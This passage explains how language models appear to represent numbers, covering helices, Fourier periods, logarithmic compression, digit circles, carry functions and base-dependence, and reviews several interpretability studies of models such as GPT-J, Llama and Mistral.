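The shift map acts on the list of values that describes each number, so it works for any set of independent directions in the model's space, even if they overlap. But when they overlap, the map stretches some distances and shrinks others, so it is not a rigid motion. A model's vectors can therefore have a perfect shift map without perfect translation symmetry.

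### From distances back to the shape

The converse also holds. If the distances between points in a sequence depend only on the difference between their numbers, the points must lie on a combination of circles and at most one line. Von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941) proved the general result for continuous curves in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*. Tingley (1985) gives a short proof for finite-dimensional spaces in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line*. The proof is even simpler for integers.

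Let T be the map that sends the point for each n to the point for n + 1. By assumption, T preserves the distance between any two points of the sequence. By a standard theorem, T extends uniquely to a rigid motion of the space that the points span. Applying T and its inverse repeatedly to the point for 0 gives the whole sequence, so the sequence is an orbit of Z acting by rigid motions.

Every rigid motion is a length-preserving linear map U followed by a fixed displacement. U rotates some planes, reverses some single directions, and leaves the rest of the space unchanged. These parts are all at right angles to one another.

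The displacement has a different effect in each part. In a plane that U rotates, the displacement only moves the center of the rotation, so the points go round a circle. In a direction that U reverses, the points alternate between two values, with period 2. In the part that U leaves unchanged, T adds the same displacement vector at every step, so the points advance along a single straight line.

Tingley's version applies to curves defined at every real number. Each whole step then consists of two equal half steps, which can't reverse a single direction, so a component of period 2 needs a full circle. The generalised helix therefore spans nine dimensions as a continuous curve, one more than at whole numbers.

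Von Neumann and Schoenberg also allowed infinitely many circles. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, restate their formula, in which a component of frequency u contributes a multiple of

sin²(ud)/u²

to the squared distance. As u approaches zero, this expression approaches d², which is the contribution of a straight line. In this sense, a line is the limit of a circle whose period and radius both grow without bound. If the sequence has finitely many components, its distances stay bounded exactly when the formula gives no weight to frequency zero, that is, when there is no line.

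Belton and colleagues add that a curve of this type repeats if and only if it passes through the same point twice. Exact translation symmetry means that the distance between two numbers' vectors depends only on the difference between the numbers. If 7 and 17 had the same vector, the distance for a difference of 10 would be zero, so every other pair of numbers ten apart, such as 20 and 30, would also share a vector.

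Mathematicians often call any curve with this symmetry a "helix". By Suzuki's definition, even a circle is a helix, although he prefers the term "screw line". *Reflection negative kernels and fractional Brownian motion* (2018) extends the word to groups other than the real numbers, and notes that every such helix comes with a representation of its group by length-preserving matrices.

The theorem implies that any sequence of vectors with translation symmetry is a generalised helix, possibly with a great many circles, so the combination of circles and a line in language models is not a separate discovery from the symmetry. The theorem doesn't determine the periods or the radii, and it doesn't require a line. It is more informative that a few periods related to 10 are enough to reproduce most of the vectors' effect on addition.

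Tingley proves that a curve with translation symmetry on an interval can be extended to the whole line in only one way that keeps the symmetry, and the same argument works for a long enough run of whole numbers. If the vectors for 0 to 99 were exactly symmetric, they would therefore determine the vector for 100. GPT-J's representation jumps at 100, so any symmetry it has among the smaller numbers does not carry over to the three-digit ones.

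### The building blocks of Z/10

Once we remove the magnitude direction and the circle of period 100, Z/10 acts on the remaining space, which splits into irreducible representations. Over the complex numbers, Z/10 has ten of these, one for each frequency from 0 to 9 turns per ten steps. A model's vectors are real, so most of the frequencies combine in pairs. For example, 1 turn and 9 turns per ten steps describe the same circle in opposite directions. This leaves six real irreducible representations.

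| Period | Rotation per step | Dimensions | Effect on the ten last digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0° | 1 | Puts all ten in the same place |
| 10 | 36° | 2 | Places them round a circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 72° | 2 | Merges digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, and keeps the five pairs in order |
| 10/3 | 108° | 2 | Places them round a circle in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3 |
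| 5/2 | 144° | 2 | Merges the same pairs, in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 180° | 1 | Separates even digits from odd ones |

The dimensions add up to ten, one for each digit. Anything that depends only on the last digit can be written as a mixture of these six components in exactly one way.

Fu and colleagues point out that Z/10 has the same structure as Z/2 and Z/5 taken together. If a number is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 7. A model could therefore identify any number's last digit from its components with periods 2 and 5 alone.

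The circle of period 10 affects which digits are close together. Suppose a model had only a circle of period 5 with radius 1 and a component of period 2 that alternates between 1 and −1. By the distance formula, the nearest digits to 7 would be 1 and 3, at a distance of 1.18, while 6 and 8 would be 2.32 away. Adding a large enough circle of period 10 makes 6 and 8 the nearest. This may partly explain the apparent redundancy of periods 2, 5 and 10, though the geometry can't show that models benefit from it.

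### A periodic signal, ten categories and a circle

A peak at period 10 can come from a model arranging the ten digits in a circle, from a signal that merely repeats, or from ten separate categories in no particular order. Researchers sometimes treat such a peak as evidence of a circle, even though the other two sources can also produce it.

The simplest periodic signal is a single value that marks whether a number ends in 0. It repeats every ten numbers but can't distinguish 3 from 7. A single cosine of period 10 also gives 3 and 7 the same value. A circle also requires a sine of the same amplitude, in a direction at right angles to the cosine's.

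Fu and colleagues found a natural example of a merely periodic signal. Without using a language model, they counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of training text. These counts have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, yet a linear probe trained on them can't identify remainders better than chance.

A model could instead treat the last digits as unordered categories, giving each digit its own direction at right angles to the other nine. Every pair of digits is then equally far apart, so we could swap any digits without changing a distance. This arrangement has 3,628,800 symmetries, one for each way of ordering ten things, while a digit circle has only 20 (ten rotations and ten reflections). Z/10 acts on both arrangements, so an action of Z/10 doesn't by itself show that the digits form a circle.

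The next table compares these arrangements. The categories have length 1 and the circle has radius 1. The second column leaves out the constant component.

| Arrangement | Periods with power | Dimensions | Distance from 7 to 8 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker for a final 0 | 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, equally | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cosine of period 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
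| Ten unordered categories | 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, equally | 9 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Digit circle | 10 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The marker and the ten categories have spectra of the same shape, and so do the cosine and the circle. The power spectrum sums power over all directions, so it doesn't show how many directions a signal occupies.

Fourier power also doesn't measure how much the numbers within one residue class differ from each other. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period 10 and its fractions depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten residue classes are. Whether a linear probe can separate the classes also depends on how widely each class spreads around its average. In their LSTM, the best ratio of the spread between class averages to the spread within classes was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer, although the LSTM had more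 power at period 10. On an ideal helix, the numbers ending in 7 are also spread out, but along the magnitude direction, which is at right angles to the circle, so this spread doesn't make the digits harder to separate.

Linear probes can rule out a merely periodic signal, but they can't distinguish unordered categories from a circle, because they can separate the digits perfectly in both cases. Levy and Geva's circular probes have the same limitation. If the ten digits have independent directions, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points in order around a circle. A circular probe could therefore succeed even if the model's own representation weren't circular.

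The relative power at different periods, or the distances between digits, are better evidence of order. Unordered categories must have equal power at all five periods, because otherwise some digits would be closer together than others. The strongest short periods in GPT-2-XL's embeddings were 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, but not 10/3. Zhou and colleagues found the same four in the outputs of attention and MLP layers when pretrained models did addition from examples in the prompt. This counts against both purely unordered digits and a single digit circle, which would have power only at period 10. These models seem to arrange last digits with some of the order of a circle, plus components that group the digits by their remainders mod 2 and mod 5.

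## Is there really a straight direction for magnitude?

No cyclic group can produce the helix's straight direction, and the evidence for that direction is weaker than the evidence for the circles. In GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 99 advance along a nearly straight direction. But the pattern breaks at 100, and over wider ranges several models space numbers more like a logarithmic scale, with large numbers crowded together. Even between 0 and 99, part of a wave with a very long period would look almost the same as a line.

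These descriptions differ mainly in step size. Steps between multiples of ten are the easiest to compare, because the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 contribute nothing to them.

| Description | Step from 10 to 20, compared with 50 to 60 | Beyond 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Equal | Steps stay the same |
| Logarithmic scale | 3.8 times as long | Steps keep shrinking |
| Slow wave, cos(πn/100) | 0.46 times as long | The curve turns back |
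| Straight segment for each number length | Equal | The curve jumps at 100 |

### Half a wave looks like a line

The wave cos(πn/100) has a period of 200, so it completes about half a cycle between n = 0 and n = 99, falling from 1 to almost −1. A straight line explains 98.6% of its variance over this range. The flattened ends are the only clear sign that it is a wave, and a little noise could hide them.

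The next table shows how well a line can match waves of other periods over 100 numbers if we choose each wave's starting point to suit the line.

| Period | Part of a turn covered | Best R² with a line |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Quarter | 0.999 |
| 200 | Half | 0.986 |
| 133 | Three quarters | 0.90 |
| 100 | Whole | 0.61 |

By itself, the wave of period 100 in the helix formula is therefore a poor substitute for a line, but slower waves are very good ones. To tell a slow wave from a line, we need numbers that cover most of the wave's period. For a period of 200, the range from 0 to 199 would be enough, since the wave would return to its start while the line kept going. In GPT-J, however, the jump at 100 interrupts this range.

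A good linear fit doesn't prove that there is a straight direction for magnitude either, because a linear probe could recover n almost perfectly from vectors that contain only waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and obtained an R² of 0.997. Half a wave alone can't match a line that closely, but a fit that uses many components can combine several waves into a nearly straight line. Adding just one more wave, which makes one and a half turns over the same range, raises the R² to 0.998.

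Conversely, the success of the all-wave probe in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* doesn't rule out a straight direction, since waves with long periods can approximate a line.

### Why PCA tends to find slow waves

The evidence for the growing component came from PCA, which tends to produce slow waves from any sequence that changes gradually. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied an extreme case. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step, so the sequence has no period and no preferred direction. They proved that for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component at step t is proportional to

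cos(πkt/n)

and accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component is half a wave, with about 61% of the variance, and the second is a whole wave, with about 15%.

This happens because nearby points in the walk are similar, and their similarity depends mainly on how many steps separate them. The matrix of similarities between points is therefore close to a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix, which PCA uses as its components, are always waves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses the same problem in neuroscience, where Shinn had shown that PCA can find "phantom oscillations" in smooth signals that contain none.

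If the vectors for 100 numbers followed a random walk, a line would fit their first component with an R² of 0.986, and their second component would have a period of 100. These look very much like the two slowest parts of the helix formula. We would therefore expect a nearly straight first component and some power at period 100 if the vectors merely drifted from each number to the next.

This objection does not explain the fast periods. In a random walk over 100 numbers, a wave of period 10 would be the 20th component and account for only about 0.15% of the variance, with no peak in the spectrum. But GPT-J's spectrum has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) makes a similar argument for networks trained on nuclear physics data. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, and the slower ones explain more variance, whereas the networks' vectors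 for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones.

Slow components need independent support. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) similarly treats a trend in PCA plots of training as meaningful only because it agrees with a separate measurement of the models' errors. Feucht and colleagues' probes on sums up to 200 provide some independent support for period 100.

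The best test for a straight direction would be whether the steps from one number's vector to the next share a constant component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk also has a constant drift, its first principal component eventually aligns with the direction of the drift, which is a true line. To look for such a drift in GPT-J's vectors, one could average the steps separately over, say, 10 to 40 and 60 to 90. On a straight line, the two averages would agree in direction and length.

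### Linear probes that measure logarithms

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) provides evidence for a direction along which position grows with the logarithm of the number. Its linear probes predicted log₂(n), because the numbers ranged from two to ten digits and probes for n itself would have been numerically unstable. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the type of probe rather than a straight line in n.

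Zhu and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B on addition questions, with 1,000 examples for each number length. The linear probes' predictions correlated strongly with the logarithms of the true numbers at every layer, and a nonlinear probe did no better. However, the probes came within 1% of the right number less than half the time.

The high correlations are less impressive than they seem, because a probe that detected only the number of digits would already reach an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers of each length were spread evenly. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they were close to the true values, so the model had added information about size within each length.

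Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's residual stream along the probe's direction while the model answered four-digit additions. In the best range of layers, this made the answer larger 73% of the time, so the direction does affect the output. But the test counted any increase as a success, so it doesn't show how numbers are spaced along the direction.

The result depends heavily on the data. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also used linear probes for log₂(n) in Mistral 7B. The R² exceeded 0.998 on a dataset that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, but fell to 0.51 in a harder test.

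### How compressed is the scale?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing more directly. They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from clusters around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and projected each model's vectors for them onto the first principal component. They estimated the factor by which the gap between clusters grows from one power of ten to the next. This factor is 10 for a linear scale, 1 for a logarithmic scale, and less than 1 for a scale more compressed than logarithmic.

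In six models, the factor ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, which is much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a line. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component barely kept the numbers in order, so its factor means little. The researchers then tried partial least squares, which finds the direction most closely related to the numbers' actual values. Mistral's factor rose from 1.05 to 14.87, and the other models' factors also rose.

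AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer the PCA result because the other method uses the numbers' values to choose its direction, which can distort the spacing. That concern is fair, but PCA is biased too, towards whatever varies most, including the length of the text. When the team replaced the numbers with random letters of matching length, Mistral and Pythia-2.8B still put the strings largely in order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Some of the apparent number line in these two models may therefore come from length.

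*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances in the whole space, which avoided having to choose a direction. It used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in ordinary sentences. In Llama 3 8B, differences in log n explained 83–88% of the variance in distances at the best layers, compared with 14–32% for differences in n. Log n also fit better than n at every layer tested in the second half of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

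That is strong evidence against a straight line from 1 to 1,000, but not for an exact logarithm, because, as Cacioli acknowledges, any smooth compression would give similar results. The test would also make a helix with a straight axis look more compressed than it is. Every tested number above 9 except 15 ends in 0, so the digit circles would spread out the numbers from 1 to 9 but not most of the larger ones.

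Straight segments could also be mistaken for a logarithmic scale. If a model placed numbers of each length on their own straight segment, and all the segments were equally long, the positions of these 26 numbers along the segments, joined end to end, would have a correlation of 0.994 with log n.

GPT-J's first principal component looks nearly linear in n between 1 and 99. It is therefore not logarithmic, since a straight line explains only about 80% of the variance of log n over this range. This finding and the evidence for a logarithmic scale may both be right, because they concern different models, ranges and measurements.

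### The comparison with human perception

People decide which of two numbers is larger more quickly for 1 and 9 than for 1 and 2, and more quickly for 1 and 2 than for 8 and 9. Psychologists explain these effects with a logarithmically compressed mental number line, according to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026). On such a line, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect is a fixed proportion of the number, which is Weber's law.

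Cacioli tested whether models behave this way by asking them to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The estimated threshold was a difference of 20% for Llama and 18% for Qwen, within the human range of 10–25%, but 53% for Mistral. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4–36% for Llama and an even wider one for Qwen. All three models have compressed distances, so compression alone doesn't produce humanlike comparisons.

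The scale is probably compressed because small numbers are much more common in text. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. For such a distribution, theories of efficient coding predict a nearly logarithmic scale, which gives more room to common values. This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not change the frequencies and retrain a model.

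### The break at 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded from the jump in GPT-J's first principal component that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different part of its space. Neither a line nor a smooth logarithmic scale has such a jump.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found similar breaks in six other models. The study compared a logarithmic scale with one that also adds a fixed distance between numbers with different numbers of digits. The second scale fitted better at both 10 and 100 in every model, at every layer in the main analysis. It raised the rank correlation with the models' distances by 0.02–0.09 at 10 and by 0.16–0.48 at 100. An artificial boundary at 150 improved the correlation by at most 0.04, and one at 15 made the fit worse.

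The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the steps around it. On an unbroken helix, all steps would be the same length. The break also appeared in Llama 3, which has a single token for each of these numbers, so a change in the number of tokens can't fully explain it.

The controls don't separate the effect of the number of digits from that of the leading digit. The boundaries at 10 and 100 change both, while those at 15 and 150 change neither. A test at 200, where only the leading digit changes, would show whether that is enough to produce a break.

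### Consequences for the symmetry

If the magnitude direction is a straight line, one shift map moves every number the same distance along it to the next, as on the ideal helix. If the direction is part of a slow wave, an exact shift map still exists, but it is a rotation. With a period of 200, each step would turn the wave by 1.8 degrees, and the cyclic group Z/200 would act on the whole representation. Half of the helix would then appear non-cyclic only because too few numbers had been examined.

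On a logarithmic scale, adding 1 moves larger numbers by less. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm, while going from 99 to 100 adds only 0.01. Multiplying by a fixed factor, such as 2, moves every number by the same distance. No single affine map can produce the shrinking steps of addition for all whole numbers, even with extra dimensions. Repeating such a map gives coordinates that either stay within fixed limits or keep reaching values at least proportional to n, and log n does neither. Over a limited range, an affine map could still approximate the steps well.

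If the numbers are represented in segments, the symmetry holds only within each segment. Suppose the two-digit numbers lie on their own perfect helix. Its shift map takes 17 to 18 and 98 to 99, but it does not take 99 to where 100 is. The three-digit numbers could have the same shift map on their own segment, or a different one. Either way, the group Z does not act on the whole sequence, because that would require a single map that takes every number to its successor.

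## Do the periods belong to the number or to its written form?

The number vectors in several models break at 10 and 100, where decimal notation adds a digit, so they partly reflect how people write numbers. The effect is modest. Cacioli found that the number of digits explains 8–15% of the variance in the distances between vectors, while the number's logarithm explains 55–63%. The periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 might also reflect decimal notation. Every whole number has a remainder mod 10 however it is written, but decimal notation shows that remainder as the last digit. In decimal, 17 and 27 both end in 7, but in base 8 they are written 21 and 33, which have no digit in common.

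The evidence suggests that the periods come from decimal notation, but that models also apply them to numbers that aren't written as digits. It is less clear whether models give each decimal digit its own circle or place the whole number on larger, smoother circles, because most experiments would give the same result either way.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva suspected from models' errors that the models represent numbers digit by digit. On 5,000 problems that each added seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model treated numbers as positions on a line and added them with some noise, most wrong answers would be close to the right one. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it chose the wrong one for 6% of pairs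 that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, so a larger difference didn't consistently make the comparison easier.

They then trained a circular probe for each digit, which in base 10 should place the digit d at an angle of 36d degrees. For comparison, they also trained probes for the same numbers' digits in other bases. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The table gives the share of numbers for which the probes got every digit right, averaged over all layers from the third onwards.

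| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 7 | 8% | 5% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% |

At the best layer, the base-10 probes reached 96% in Llama and 100% in Mistral.

The comparison is a little unfair to small bases, because a number below 2,000 can have 11 digits in base 2 but at most four in base 10. If errors in different digits were independent, 16% accuracy in base 2 would mean the probes got about 85% of individual digits right. But base 7 also needs at most four digits, and its scores are still very low. Base 5 probably does better because 5 divides 10, so the last digit in base 5 depends only on the last decimal digit.

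The failure in base 2,000 is weak evidence that models don't represent the whole number, because the probe had to place 2,000 numbers on one circle, only 0.18 degrees apart. Kadlčík and colleagues later recovered exact numbers by combining many waves.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit without carrying, so moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The output was exactly right in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens digit. In about half of all cases it was right or close, for example with the chosen digit off by one. A comparable intervention along a straight direction succeeded less than 1% of the time.

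The circles therefore influence the output, but the success rate is low, especially since the researchers had to multiply the reversed component by 19. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information may have left the number's position before layer 3.

### Does the tens digit have its own circle?

For the units digit, a digit circle is the same as the helix formula's circle of period 10. For the tens digit, the representation could be either a digit circle, which stays still from 10 to 19 and jumps by 36 degrees at 20, or the helix formula's circle of period 100, which moves by 3.6 degrees each time the number increases by 1.

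| Number | Units-digit circle | Tens-digit circle | Smooth circle of period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 288° | 36° | 64.8° |
| 19 | 324° | 36° | 68.4° |
| 20 | 0° | 72° | 72° |
| 21 | 36° | 72° | 75.6° |

Circular probes can't distinguish a smooth circle of period 100 from a circle for the tens digit. If a model has only the smooth circle, a probe can rotate it back by 16.2 degrees, which puts the numbers 10 to 19 within 16.2 degrees of the angle for the tens digit 1. The boundaries with the neighboring digits are 18 degrees from that angle, so without noise the probe would get every tens digit right. If a model has only the tens-digit circle, a linear probe for the smooth wave of period 100 would still reach an R² of 0.97.

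Levy and Geva's intervention has the same problem. Half a turn of the smooth circle adds 50 to the last two digits without carrying into the hundreds, which is the same as adding 5 to the tens digit. Levy and Geva also averaged Llama's vectors over all numbers with the same tens digit and found that the ten averages formed a ring, but averages from a smooth circle would form a ring too.

A smaller turn of 18 degrees would be a better test, because it should add 5 to the number on a smooth circle but would leave a tens-digit circle halfway between two digits. The Fourier spectrum could also help distinguish them, since the jumps of a tens-digit circle would produce small extra peaks near periods 9.1 and 11.1, each with about 1% of the circle's power.

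Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 20, 50 and 100 from sums in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that decimal digits beyond the units also matter. These periods are ten times 2, 5 and 10, as we would expect if the model arranges the tens digit in much the same way as the units digit. Remainders mod 100 could also produce periods such as 4 and 25, but the probes did not reliably recover those.

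### What carrying does to the group

Two independent digit circles have the symmetry of Z/10 × Z/10, the group of digit pairs in which each digit wraps around by itself. Counting from 0 to 99 and then starting again gives Z/100. Both groups have 100 members, but only addition in Z/100 carries from the units digit to the tens digit. So 19 + 1 is 20 in Z/100 but 10 in Z/10 × Z/10, where the units digit wraps to 0 and the tens digit stays at 1.

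Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, describe both cases with one rule for adding two-digit numbers:

(a₂, a₁) + (b₂, b₁) = (a₂ + b₂ + f(a₁, b₁), a₁ + b₁)

Here a₂ and b₂ are the tens digits, a₁ and b₁ are the units digits, and each sum wraps around at 10. The carry function f determines how much to add to the tens digit. If f is always 0, the result is Z/10 × Z/10. If f is 1 whenever a₁ and b₁ add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise, the result is Z/100.

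In both groups, the multiples of ten form a copy of Z/10, and ignoring the tens digit leaves another copy of Z/10. Mathematicians call a group built from two others in this way an extension. Not every carry function produces a group, because the result must not depend on which numbers we add first. This requires

f(n, m) + f(n + m, p) = f(m, p) + f(n, m + p)

for all digits n, m and p, with sums again wrapping around at 10. A function that satisfies this condition is a cocycle. For 7 + 5 + 8, the ordinary carry passes the test. Adding 7 and 5 first carries 1 and leaves 2, and adding 8 then carries another 1. Adding 5 and 8 first carries 1 and leaves 3, and adding 7 carries another 1. Both orders carry 2 in total, and the sum is 20.

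Relabeling the numbers can change the carry function but can't remove it. Without a carry, two-digit addition would be addition in Z/10 × Z/10, where ten copies of any element sum to (0, 0), whereas in Z/100 ten copies of 1 sum to 10. Dawes and colleagues count b^(b−2) carry functions that reproduce ordinary two-digit addition in base b under some relabeling of the numbers. In base 10 there are 100 million, and the one children learn at school is among the simplest.

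The difference matters for the helix. On a smooth circle of period 100, the shift map turns every number by the same angle. If the units and tens digits have only their own separate circles, no single affine map can take every number to the next. The map would have to leave the tens digit in place for nine of the ten units digits and turn it for the last one, but an affine map that leaves it in place for those nine must also do so for the tenth. For such a map to exist, the model would need further dimensions that depend on both digits together.

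### Why carrying might favor an ordered circle

Dawes and colleagues also tested how easily small recurrent networks learn different carry functions. They trained the networks on three-digit sums in bases 3, 4 and 5, presenting one pair of digits at a time, starting with the units. With the ordinary carry, the networks were almost perfect on six-digit sums and remained accurate on sums of up to ten digits. They did much worse with the more irregular carry functions.

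One experiment used input digits arranged in a circle, so that each digit's vector resembled those of its neighbors. In base 5, networks learned the ordinary carry faster when the digits were in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 than in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The reverse was true for carry functions that follow the second order. This suggests one reason for a model to put digits in order instead of treating them as ten unrelated labels. However, the experiment started with the digits in circles, so it doesn't show that carrying creates them.

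In a follow-up blog post, Dawes looked at the vectors that similar networks learn when the digits start out as unrelated labels. After training on base 10, the ten digit vectors fitted a helix with one circle and one straight direction, with an R² of 0.883. In most bases from 3 to 10, the helix fitted the digits better in their true order than in random orders. These results are early, involve no interventions, and concern single digits rather than whole numbers.

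Carrying could explain why even a single digit would need a straight direction. Both 3 + 4 and 8 + 9 end in 7, so adding angles on the digit circle gives the same position for both. Only 8 + 9 carries, because its digits add up to at least 10, and a straight direction could represent the sizes needed to detect this. Dawes proposes removing the straight direction to see whether carrying fails.

### Training on addition alone

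If the periods come from written numbers, a model might learn them from written arithmetic without any other text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters from random initialization only on addition problems. Their tokeniser split long numbers into groups of three digits, so a nine-digit number took three tokens.

With numbers of up to nine digits, every run produced sharp peaks in the spectrum, and probes recovered remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits and sums of at most 999, the probes stayed near chance and the spectrum varied between runs. A circular probe for the last digit was 84% accurate on a model from the nine-digit task and 11% accurate on one from the three-digit task.

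Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each output token requires. Take 417,650 + 205,480 = 623,130. The last tokens of the two numbers are 650 and 480, which add up to 1,130, but the last token of the answer is 130. In general,

output token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1,000

so the model has to learn addition that wraps around. These models use the same vectors for reading tokens and for scoring possible outputs, so this requirement directly shapes the number embeddings. On the three-digit task, no sum ever wraps around, and the model can treat the numbers as points on a line or simply memorize many of the roughly 500,000 sums.

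The two tasks also differ in the length of the numbers and the variety of the problems, so six-digit addition provided a closer comparison. A model that split numbers into groups of three digits learned the periods, while one that gave most six-digit numbers their own token did not. This supports the explanation, although the second model had up to a million number tokens to learn, and each appeared much less often in training.

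The explanation also resolves an apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found no periodic components in a GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random initialization. They used numbers up to 260, so every number and every sum was a single token. Their task therefore resembled the three-digit task, with no wrapping around. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for a pretrained GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on the same problems, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the periodic components come from pretraining. In the later experiments, however, training on addition alone was enough to produce them when the numbers spanned several tokens. Models can also learn the same periods from ordinary text in other ways.

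### Changing the base

Fu and colleagues repeated the six-digit task in other bases. The model trained in base 10 learned separable residue classes mod 2, 5 and 10, and the model trained in base 15 learned them mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and probe accuracy stayed at chance.

The contrast between bases 10 and 15 is the best evidence that the periods depend on the notation. Whole numbers and the rules of addition are the same in both bases, and only the written form differs.

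Fu and colleagues explain all three results with the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, addition mod pq splits into independent additions mod p and mod q if p and q have no common factor. Addition mod 10 therefore splits into mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into mod 3 and mod 5. Addition mod 16 does not split this way because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, and they argue that the model then has too little incentive to learn remainders mod 2.

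This explanation of base 16 is not convincing. Addition mod 16 does not split into independent parts, but the sum mod 16 still determines the sum mod 2, 4 and 8, so a component of period 2 could help. The argument also makes the wrong prediction for base 10. In the nine-digit task, each token wraps around at 1,000, and Z/1000 splits into Z/8 and Z/125. Neither splits further, for the same reason that Z/16 does not, so the theorem gives no reason to expect periods 2 and 5 in particular.

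The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition mod 113 is another counterexample. It learned clear periodic components, although Z/113 does not split into smaller groups because 113 is prime.

Pretrained models also learn remainders that the theorem does not explain. On Fu and colleagues' 100-point scale, probes for remainders mod 4 scored 96 on Llama 3.2 1B and 98 on DeepSeek-V3. Probes for mod 3 scored nearly 100 on Llama 3 8B, although 3 does not divide 10. This evidence is less direct, because these remainders may help models predict ordinary text for reasons unrelated to addition.

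The base-16 model may instead have learned circles related to the whole token. If its tokens held three digits, sums would wrap around at 4,096, and the model could use a circle that the numbers go around, say, five times between 0 and 4,096. Numbers with the same remainder mod 16 would spread around the whole circle, so a linear probe would fail to group them. This would fit the peaks at arbitrary periods. Or the model may not have learned to add well, in which case we would not expect useful periods.

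Experiments in more bases would help test the theorem. It predicts that bases 8, 9 and 27 will fail like base 16, that base 12 will give remainders mod 3 and 4, and that base 14 will give remainders mod 2 and 7.

### A prism and a built-in set of circles

The split of a single decimal digit into Z/2 and Z/5 can be visible in the geometry of a model's representations. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers. Its representations of the digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

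A circle of period 5 and a component of period 2 together produce this pentagonal prism. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at matching corners of the two pentagons. Adding 1 rotates the prism by a fifth of a turn and swaps the pentagons. Ten such steps return every digit to its place, so Z/10 acts on the prism just as it acts on a digit circle, even though consecutive digits are always on different pentagons.

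Other researchers have built the periods into a model from the start. In 2025, Zhou, Fu and colleagues proposed Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE), which gives each number a single token and fills part of its vector with the sines and cosines for periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, using one pair for each digit. On six-digit decimal addition, models with FoNE needed 64 times less training data than models with ordinary tokens to reach 99% accuracy.

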